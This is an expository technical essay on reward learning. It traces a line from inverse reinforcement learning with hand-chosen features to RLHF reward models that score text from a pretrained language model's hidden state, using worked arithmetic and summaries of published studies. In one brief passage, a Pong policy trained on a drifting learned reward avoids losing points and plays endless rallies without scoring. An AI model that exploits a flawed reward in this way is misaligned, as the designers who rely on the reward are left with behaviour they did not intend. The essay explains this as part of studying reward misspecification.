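# From hand-chosen reward features to pretrained language-model representations

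## Reward functions built from hand-chosen features

A reward function assigns a number to every situation a machine can be in, or to every output it can produce, with higher numbers for better ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The trained system is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, such as how a car steers and brakes in each traffic situation or which words a chatbot writes in reply to a prompt. A video game's score is a ready-made reward function, but there isn't one for driving well or answering helpfully, so researchers try to learn it from what people do or from what they say they prefer.

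A learned reward function has to depend on measurable properties, called features, such as the speed of a car or the length of an answer. A feature map, written φ, turns a situation into a list of feature values, and each feature has a numerical weight that sets how much it counts and in which direction. In classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, a designer chose the features by hand and the algorithm learned only the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's choices between outputs, nobody lists the features. The reward function instead computes its score from the internal representation of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text.

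### From demonstrations to weights

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They treated the reward as a table with one entry per state (a complete description of the situation at one moment) in small problems, and approximated it with a linear function when there were too many states to tabulate.

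Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the linear version into a way of teaching a machine by example. Their motivating case was highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that although they could drive, they could not confidently write down the weights. So they assumed a form for the reward and left the weights unknown:

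R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here s is a state, φ(s) is its list of k feature values, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of k weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come out in front:

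V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. Once the features are fixed, μ(π) is enough to compute the policy's value under any weights. The algorithm needs an environment simulator, the feature map and some demonstrations.

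1. Average the discounted features over the expert's demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E.
2. Pick an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If even that margin is no more than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, run ordinary reinforcement learning with those weights as the reward, add the resulting policy to the collection, and go back to step 3.

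When the loop ends, a person can inspect the collected policies and choose one. Or the algorithm can mix them, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's.

Why matching features is enough takes one line to prove. Suppose the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε

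The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, is at most 1 because the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. The inequality holds for every such w, so it holds for the expert's true weights, which the algorithm never has to find. Abbeel and Ng stress that their method may end with the wrong reward function and still produce a policy about as good as the expert's. But the proof requires the assumption, used in the first equality, that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features on the list.

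For example, suppose a driver cares about speed (as a fraction of the car's maximum), collisions (the share of time in contact with another car) and time off the road (the share of time on the verge). The true weights are 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, but the algorithm does not see them. Multiplying the feature expectations by 1 − γ makes each one a weighted average between 0 and 1, which is easier to read.

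| Policy | Speed | Collisions | Off road | Value under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.230 |
| First policy: full speed, ignoring traffic | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.130 |
| Second policy: parked | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Third policy | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.228 |

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler variant of step 3, which uses as weights the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the nearest point reached so far. Subtracting the feature expectations in the first row of policies from the expert's gives weights of −0.20, −0.30 and −0.05. All three are negative, so the best policy under them is to park. Comparing the expert with the parked car then corrects the sign of the weight on speed. The next round gives roughly 0.07, −0.22 and −0.02, which reward speed, penalize collisions and slightly penalize driving on the verge. The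 last row of the table shows a policy that does well under those weights. Its feature expectations lie about 0.045 from the expert's, so the guarantee caps the loss at 0.045, and the actual loss is 0.002. The weights are still inaccurate, since they make a collision count about three times as much as speed, whereas the driver's own ratio is less than two.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a highway simulator with 15 features: five for the car's lateral position, including the verge on either side, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. The learned weights make it easy to see what a policy is trying to do. For the style that avoided other cars and preferred the right lane, the weight on collisions was −0.077 and the right lane had the highest weight of any lane. For the style that hit as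 many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The guarantee concerns behaviour, but recovering the reward itself is harder because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any driver's behaviour. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue in every version of the problem and proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

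Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that changing the scale of a reward never changes the best policy. Other differences between rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake from a demonstration in one kitchen. If the robot will only work in that kitchen, two rewards that produce the same behaviour there are interchangeable. In another kitchen, with options that the first one lacked, the two rewards can lead to different behaviour.

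Matching features leaves a choice open too, since many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions that fit the data, take the one that commits itself to nothing further. Applied to paths through an environment, the principle gives

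P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z

where f is the sum of the features along the path and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely. An expert's mistakes no longer break the model, because a poor path is merely improbable. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the probability of the demonstrated paths. At each step it moves the weights by the difference between the demonstrated feature counts and the counts the model expects. The process comes to rest when the two agree, so the matching guarantee carries over.

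Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and number of turns of each kind. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest road. This is a good result for such a short list. However, Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers weigh time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, and only time is close to anything on the list. Safety and stress can affect the prediction only through the road types and turns that go with them. The list also omits time of day, although the taxis drove at all hours. The maximum-entropy principle can only select among explanations that use the listed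 features, so it cannot add a missing one.

### A concern missing from the list

Suppose the driver in the example above also wants to stay away from pedestrians, but the designer did not think of this. The street has people along the kerb for half its length. The true reward now has an extra term of minus 0.3 for any moment spent within two metres of a pedestrian.

The expert slows down and pulls over to the opposite verge when people are near, which gives average features of 0.60 for speed, 0 for collisions and 0.20 for time off the road. Under the true reward this is worth 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14. The expert's behaviour is sensible, because driving as before, at 0.80 and 0.05, would pass close to pedestrians half the time and be worth only 0.08.

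The algorithm's input is three columns of numbers. It has to find weights under which the expert does at least as well as both the ordinary driver and a parked car. Collisions are zero in all three cases, so they drop out. If a is the weight on speed and b is the weight on time off the road, matching or beating the ordinary driver requires 0.15b ≥ 0.20a, and matching or beating the parked car requires 0.60a + 0.20b ≥ 0. The first condition makes b positive if a is positive, and the second makes b positive if a is negative. Apart from the empty solution in which both weights are zero, every reward function that fits the expert therefore rewards the car for leaving the road, even though the true weight on leaving the road is −0.2.

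So the algorithm has inferred a preference for driving on the verge from what was only a precaution. A car that follows this reward will pull over for no reason on an empty road, and will steer towards people walking along the verge.

Matching feature expectations does not help here. A policy can slow down and use the verge only on the empty stretches, then drive close past the pedestrians, and still have averages of exactly 0.60, 0 and 0.20. In that case ε is zero and the guaranteed maximum loss is zero, but the policy's true value is 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01, a loss of 0.15. Abbeel and Ng covered this case in a short remark that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by some leftover term, the loss is at most proportional to the largest value that term can take. They call this graceful degradation. The description is fair when the term is small, but here it covers driving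 close to pedestrians, and the bound, though correct, is too large to be useful.

Abbeel and Ng's paper includes staying far from pedestrians in its opening list of what drivers care about, but none of the simulator's 15 features concerns pedestrians. This omission did no harm because the simulated highway had only cars on it.

Hand-chosen features still had three advantages. They brought in prior knowledge, since a designer who chose "distance to the nearest car" had already excluded the colour of the car and the shape of the clouds. They also kept the search small. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations that suffices for the guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, and in a grid-world test their algorithm learned from fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which of 64 features mattered. Finally, they made the learned reward function easier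 to interpret, since each weight applied to a named feature.

A hand-chosen list of features left out anything the designer had forgotten or could not measure. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is easy to state in English but hard to express as a function of the car's state. They also note that a linear reward can represent any reward function if every combination of state and action has its own feature. This removes the risk of omission but also most of the benefits of using features, because nothing learned about one state then carries over to another. They left the automatic construction of features as an open problem.

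### Generating features, or asking for them

One response is to generate many candidate features automatically and keep the useful ones. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with the raw state variables and adds every square and every product of two variables. A learned policy that matches the expert's average for each of these features also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states. To shorten the list, the method estimates the probability of each expert trajectory and ranks the features by how well they predict it.

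The selection method was tested on three standard control problems. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 500, features picked by hand using domain knowledge and repeated trial and error scored 93. The full set of candidates scored 115 and the selected subset 455. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing up to a target height, the hand-picked features scored −500, the selected ones −135 and the full set −132. The hand-picked features were competitive only on the pendulum. A designer's list can therefore fail even on a textbook task where nothing important is hidden, because people are bad at guessing which combinations of variables matter. Selection is also limited, because products of state variables can only describe what those variables already record. If the state doesn't include pedestrians, selection can't produce a pedestrian feature.

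Another response is to drop the hand-chosen features and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the raw state. This approach, called deep IRL, learns its features implicitly. It needs more data, and its rewards can be wrong in states far from the demonstrations, because many functions of a high-dimensional state fit the same few demonstrations.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that nobody can specify in advance every feature that users of a household robot might care about. Their robot therefore starts with a short list of features and asks for what is missing. In their running example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. If no feature on the list involves the laptop, no choice of weights can explain the push.

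The robot detects this with a confidence parameter, β. The model assumes people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). A high β means the person's behaviour fits the listed features well, and a β near zero means it looks random. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer follow-up by the same group, keeps this test. The person then gives a few "feature traces". For each one, they place the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and move it away until the distance feels comfortable. Each point on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later point, so a trace of 39 points yields 741 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons,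 using a formula also used to train reward models for text. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and goes back to the original push to work out the feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep IRL on three tasks in which one relevant feature was missing. They gave the deep network the known features and more data points than their method had, but their method still came closer to the true reward at every amount of data. In another study, 12 people taught features in a simulator, and rewards built on those features again beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

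The study did not test whether a person who pushes a robot's arm can work out which feature the robot is missing, because the participants had technical backgrounds and the experimenters told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that anyone could give traces for something as abstract as comfort. Even with a state of only 27 numbers, accidental correlations made training on positions and orientations together so difficult that they reported results for one or the other.

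It is also unsettled whether naming the missing feature first is the better use of a person's time. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares a method that learns a reward from scratch, using demonstrations, corrections and preferences, with two others. One starts from known features, and the other first learns the missing features from traces. A simulated human gave ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature. The method that learned from scratch did better than both others whenever at least one feature was missing.

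Even with a complete list of features, a robot can fail to learn the right reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, and studies what happens when the right feature is present but the demonstrations contain little information about it. A person concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at widely varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was just busy with the cup, since both produce the same scattered data. The method flags features whose values vary suspiciously widely across demonstrations, names them to the user in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the learned reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories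 when the robot had named the feature, and made it slightly worse when it had not. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study does not measure the effect of wrong guesses.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues mixed four relevant features with four distractors, such as the distance to a fork, and had a pretrained language model, GPT-5.2, pick out the ones a typical person would care about. The model thus did some of the designer's work of choosing features. The features it chose from still had names, and a person could check its choice.

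### Linear weights on a pretrained encoding

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown et al., 2020) is the closest of these works to the border between hand-chosen features and pretrained representations. It learns rewards for Atari games, where the pixels on the screen offer no obvious features and writing features by hand for every game would be tedious. Its method, Bayesian REX, keeps the linear reward w·φ(s) but computes φ with a neural network that is trained beforehand and then frozen. The network turns the screen into a short list of numbers, and Bayesian REX learns only the weights on that list.

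Its evidence consists of comparisons: of two recorded stretches of play, which is better? Under weights w, the probability that stretch A is better than stretch B is

exp(w·Φ(A)) / (exp(w·Φ(A)) + exp(w·Φ(B)))

where Φ adds up the encoded features over the whole stretch. (The full formula also has a constant that sets how reliable the comparisons are.) Because the network is frozen, Φ needs computing only once per stretch, and trying out a new set of weights then costs a few multiplications. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had to run reinforcement learning afresh for every new guess. The saving let Brown and colleagues draw 200,000 samples of possible weight vectors, in proportion to how well each one fits the comparisons. The result is a whole distribution over reward functions, which shows how far the data leave the reward undecided. Bayesian versions of ordinary IRL offer the same thing in principle,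 but Gleave and Toyer note that they are difficult to scale beyond small problems.

Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives, so the only information about success came from the comparisons. On all five games, the policy trained on the inferred reward scored higher on average than the best demonstration it had learned from. On three of the five, it also beat T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same kind of comparisons.

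The algebra is the same as Abbeel and Ng's, so the true reward must still be a weighted sum of whatever the network encodes, but a designer can no longer check whether it is. A designer can read a list of 15 driving features and notice that pedestrians are missing, but the outputs of an Atari encoder have no names, so a reader can't interpret a large weight on one of them. An earlier version of Bayesian REX, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), had the advantage of taking its encoder from networks that T-REX had already trained on pairwise preferences, so its features came from the same kind of judgment that the weights then had to explain. A reward model for text keeps the final layer of linear weights, but its encoding comes from a language model that learned mainly to predict text.

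## How a reward model scores text with a pretrained language model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Nearly all of its network comes from the base model, a language model already trained to predict text. Developers add one small layer at the end and train the resulting model on people's choices between responses.

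### From text to score

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue and the response is three sentences long. The score comes out in four steps.

1. The software joins the prompt and the response, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a marker for the end of the text.
2. The base model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and the ones before it.
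3. The reward model takes the vector that the final layer produces at the last token. This is the hidden state, h.
4. The reward head multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b.

r = w·h + b

The last token matters because information in these models flows only from left to right. The hidden state at the fifth token cannot depend on the sixth, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole text. That text includes the prompt, so the same response gets a different hidden state, and usually a different score, when it answers a different question. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes scoring from the last token's hidden state as the most common design today.

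When a language model writes text, the same hidden state goes through a different final layer, the unembedding, which computes a score for every token that could come next. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,280 numbers in each hidden state. To turn such a model into a reward model, a developer replaces the 50,257 next-token scores with a single score. The reward head computes this score from the hidden state with only 1,280 weights and one constant, so almost all of the computation happens in the layers before it.

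### Training on preference pairs

A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, rather than scoring each one. This makes a preference pair. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the responses changed during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) likewise found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compare two things more consistently than they score one.

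The formula that Bayesian REX applied to stretches of Atari play also connects these choices to scores. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks things by pairwise contests, and it has a shorter form:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

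Training looks for the parameters that make the labels most probable. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the training algorithm reduces its average over the data set. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the chosen response is behind.

An example with three-number hidden states shows the arithmetic. Let the weights be w = (1, 2, 0.5) and let b = 0.

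| Response | Hidden state h | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.15 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.15 = 2.15 |

The difference is −1, so the model gives A a 0.27 chance of winning. Suppose that the first number tracks how correct a response is and the second tracks its length. Then this reward model prefers a long, mostly wrong answer to a short, mostly right one, because it weights length twice as heavily as correctness. (Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and none of them comes with a name like this.)

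Now suppose the labeler chose A. A training step moves the weights by the difference between the two hidden states, multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome:

change in w ∝ (1 − 0.27) × (h_A − h_B) = 0.73 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (0.44, −0.58, 0)

A step of exactly this size changes the weights to about (1.44, 1.42, 0.5) and raises A's chance of winning to 0.43. The weight on correctness rises and the weight on length falls. If the labeler had chosen B, both weights would have moved the other way, but by less, because the model already gave B the higher probability of winning.

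This is the maximum-entropy IRL update, demonstrated features minus expected features, applied to a choice between two texts. The demonstrated features are h_A and the expected features are 0.27 h_A + 0.73 h_B, so the difference is 0.73 (h_A − h_B).

Labelers can also compare more than two responses at once, so they read the prompt only once for several comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, labelers ranked four to nine responses, and each ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs overlap so much that a reward model overfits if they are scattered through the training data, so developers process all the pairs from one prompt together. Most developers also go through the data only once.

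### Why only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends on the two scores only through their difference, r_chosen − r_rejected. The constant b appears in both scores and cancels, so in the example it could be 0 or 1,000 without changing any prediction. The third entry of the hidden state is 0.3 for both responses, so its contribution cancels too, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on that entry's weight.

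The labels also don't determine any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could add five points to every response about cooking and subtract five from every response about tax law and still fit the labels equally well, because labelers only compared responses to the same prompt. So a score of 2.15 on one prompt and 1.15 on another isn't evidence that the first response is better. Reinforcement learning can still use these scores because the policy can't choose its prompt. But someone who builds a training set by keeping every response above a fixed score could end up selecting for certain prompts instead of good answers.

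The spacing of the scores does affect the predictions. Doubling all the scores in the example would cut A's chance from 0.27 to 0.12. So the labels give some information about scale as long as people are sometimes inconsistent. But the resulting scale has no special meaning for the reinforcement learning that follows, and Christiano and colleagues treat it as arbitrary. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) does too, and rescales its rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 because training is very sensitive to this number.

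Developers therefore choose a zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the average score of the human-written summaries in their data to 0. The zero point matters when a developer adds rewards by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that failed to end in the right place. This score discouraged the error only because ordinary summaries scored around 0, and it would have encouraged the error if they had scored around −10.

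### The hidden state in place of φ

The formula w·h + b is classic IRL's w·φ(s) with h in place of φ(s) and a constant b added. The constant makes no difference, as shown above, so the two reward functions differ only in where the features come from and what evidence sets the weights.

| | Abbeel and Ng | Bayesian REX | Reward model for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 15 named measurements of a driving scene | Unnamed outputs of an image network | Unnamed hidden state of a language model |
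| Evidence | Demonstrations by an expert | Comparisons of recorded play | Comparisons of responses |
| What the preference or demonstration data change | The weights | The weights | The weights and, usually, the features |

Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, argues that RLHF as a whole is a kind of IRL. In this account, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The simulator that IRL requires is trivial because it only adds that token to the text. RLHF can therefore follow the two steps of IRL, first fitting a reward to recorded human judgments and then running reinforcement learning on fresh text from the policy.

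Sun uses this to explain why RLHF can do better than training a model to copy good responses. A policy that learns only by copying can drift into situations its examples never covered and make further errors there. In the worst case, its expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the text. A learner that practises on its own output can keep that number proportional to the length, but this bound assumes that an expert can give the right action in any situation the learner reaches. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for the expert, and it is trained only on labels for earlier responses. The advantage lasts only as long as its scores stay accurate on new responses. They did not always stay accurate when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and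 played endless rallies.

A reward model also learns from different evidence than classic IRL does. Abbeel and Ng's expert had to drive well, whereas a labeler only has to recognise the better of two responses, both of which a machine may have written. This appealed to Christiano and colleagues, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip that no human could have demonstrated with its body. Lambert calls the two problems closely related but notes that researchers often treat them as separate fields because the methods have little in common in practice.

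In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran a maximum-margin form of IRL, descended from Abbeel and Ng's, with hidden states as the features. They asked whether someone who sees only the behaviour of an RLHF-trained model can work out the reward behind it. They used RLHF to train two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward in advance.

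They then treated the trained model as the expert and the model before RLHF as the inferior alternative. They froze the base model, computed h for both models' outputs, and fitted only a linear layer, w·h + b, so that the expert's outputs scored higher. The loss penalized wrongly ordered pairs more steeply than it rewarded correctly ordered ones. The fitting ran for up to 60 rounds, each using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences.

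The paper reports inconsistent accuracy figures for separating toxic from non-toxic sentences with the recovered reward. The abstract gives up to 85%, while the main text gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. An appendix breaks down the errors on the 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, so guessing would give 50%. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, or about 75% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or about 85% overall. The appendix figures are safer to use because they match the abstract and come from an explicit count of errors.

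A weighted sum of frozen hidden states can detect toxicity fairly well, even in a very small language model, but it is less clear that the method recovered the original reward. On the test sentences, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the classifier that had supplied the RLHF reward only 72% of the time. Eight versions of the smaller model's recovered reward, from different rounds of training, classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different scores, which is the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in every form of IRL. When the original RLHF had barely changed the smaller model's behaviour, the recovered reward classed every test sentence as non-toxic.

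Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain the models from their starting point. On one benchmark, 5.6% of the smaller model's outputs were toxic before RLHF, 4.2% after the original RLHF and 4.1% after RLHF with the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%. The recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as the original, although the original had reduced it only slightly in the larger model.

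One reason they give for choosing a linear reward is that each entry of φ has "a clear, human-interpretable meaning", so the weights show what the model promotes. This would be true of hand-chosen features such as a count of slurs, but not of the hidden states they used in their experiment, whose entries have no such meaning.

### Frozen and fine-tuned features

Joselowitz and colleagues kept the base model frozen, as Bayesian REX did with its image network, so only the weights w were learned from the data. The Bradley–Terry loss then reduces to logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. This assumes, as Abbeel and Ng did, that what people value is a weighted sum of the available features. If two responses have the same hidden state, they get the same score whatever the weights are.

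Developers of reward models usually fine-tune the whole network instead. Each preference pair then adjusts the parameters in every layer as well as the reward head, which changes the hidden states. In the worked example, where the labeler chose A, the loss falls fastest if A's hidden state moves in the direction of w and B's moves the opposite way. Since w is (1, 2, 0.5), the largest push on A is in its second entry, which tracked length. But A is the short response, and if training raises that entry for short responses that people like, the entry no longer measures length, even if the head's weights stay the same.

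Fine-tuning therefore removes the strict limit. A large enough network that can change its own features can represent almost any reward function, even with a linear head. The remaining limit is data. Ziegler and colleagues had between 5,000 and 60,000 human judgments for a network with 774 million parameters, far too few to teach it what words mean. Their reward model had to rely on distinctions that the base model already represented or that a small adjustment could produce. Fine-tuning thus replaces the assumption that human preferences are a weighted sum of the entries of h with a looser one that is harder to state, that the features people care about are easy to learn when training starts from the pretrained weights.

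When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time starting again from the pretrained language model with a new random head. They also tried to use one network as both the reward model and the policy, hoping that each task would help the other. This failed because the policy trained on two million responses and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. To keep the network good at both tasks, they would have had to repeat the labels so many times that the reward model would have overfitted.

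### How reward models came to start from language models

The reward networks of Christiano and colleagues learned everything from the comparisons. For simulated robots, the network had two layers of 64 units. For Atari games, it had four convolutional layers, which look for local patterns in an image, followed by a layer of 64 units and the final score. Even these small networks departed from earlier work on learning from preferences, which had assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. Small networks were enough because the tasks were visually simple and each network learned only one. Each standard benchmark task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human judgments. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used convolutional networks again a year later.

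Ziegler and colleagues initialised their reward model from a pretrained language model because "the reward model needs to understand language". They present this as a premise, supported by earlier work in which pretrained models beat models trained from scratch on ordinary language tasks. Their results fit the premise. Training a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone worked as well with 5,000 judgments as with 20,000. They suggest that this may be because language models already learn to recognise sentiment by predicting text, so the reward model needs only a few labels to use that knowledge. Summarisation, where quality has many dimensions, needed far more labels and went less well.

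Stiennon and colleagues started from a pretrained model that they had further trained to imitate human summaries, and replaced its output layer with a randomly initialised linear head. They don't explain why they chose this starting point, but one of their experiments bears on it. They trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. The larger gain from model size suggests that much of a reward model's accuracy comes from its base model, although a larger network might also make better use of the labels.

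Another of their tests shows what the hidden state adds to simple measurements of text. They took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The swap would barely change word counts or lengths, but the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

By 2022 the design was routine. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes it in one sentence of an appendix as replacing the unembedding layer with a layer that outputs a single number. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) argues that reward models always need a pretrained language model because matching human preferences "requires comprehensive capabilities of natural languages". Its version pools the hidden states instead of taking only the last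 one, and can also keep training the base model to imitate the preferred responses. The main departure from the design is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a reward implied by the policy's probabilities.

### Why a linear head does not make the reward readable

Abbeel and Ng could tell from the weight on collisions whether a policy avoided them. A reward head is also a list of weights, so one might try to interpret it by working out what the largest weights stand for.

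The worked example shows why this fails. If the hidden state instead contains the sum and the difference of correctness and length, and the weights change from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and −0.5, the scores stay the same. Response A now has the entries 0.9 and 0.7, which contribute 1.35 − 0.35 = 1, and Response B has 1.1 and −0.7, which contribute 1.65 + 0.35 = 2. Every other response also gets the same score in both versions, but in the second one neither entry is correctness or length, and neither weight measures how much correctness or length counts toward the score. Nothing in language-model training favours the version that a person would find easier to read.

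A more promising approach is to ask which parts of the network produce the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for this. It relies on the fact that each layer of the base model adds its output to a running total and that h is the final total. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from an MLP component, which processes each position by itself. Because the head is linear, the score splits in the same way:

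r = w·(token embedding) + Σ w·(attention output) + Σ w·(MLP output) + b

A model with 32 layers has 64 components, and each one gets an exact share of the score. (The equation treats a final rescaling step as part of w.) Nadaf applied this decomposition to two widely used eight-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. In both, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 preference pairs, on helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork-Reward, the two MLPs before it were nearly always among the top ten too. Judging by these shares, the reward seems to arise at the very end of the network.

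Nadaf then tested whether the shares show which components matter, using activation patching. This method runs the model on the preferred response but swaps in one component's output from the rejected response, and measures how far the score moves. Components with larger shares did not tend to have larger effects. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but swapping them hardly changed the score. Swapping the first MLP changed it by 30.31 points, although its share was unremarkable.

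Part of the explanation is that the first layers add little to the total directly, but every later layer builds on their output, so disturbing them affects all later layers. Nadaf adds that late components are redundant and that parallel paths make up for the loss of one. This cannot fully explain the result for the last MLP, since no layer comes after it to compensate. The last MLP may add about the same amount to the score of both responses, in which case its large contribution cancels in the comparison, like the constant b.

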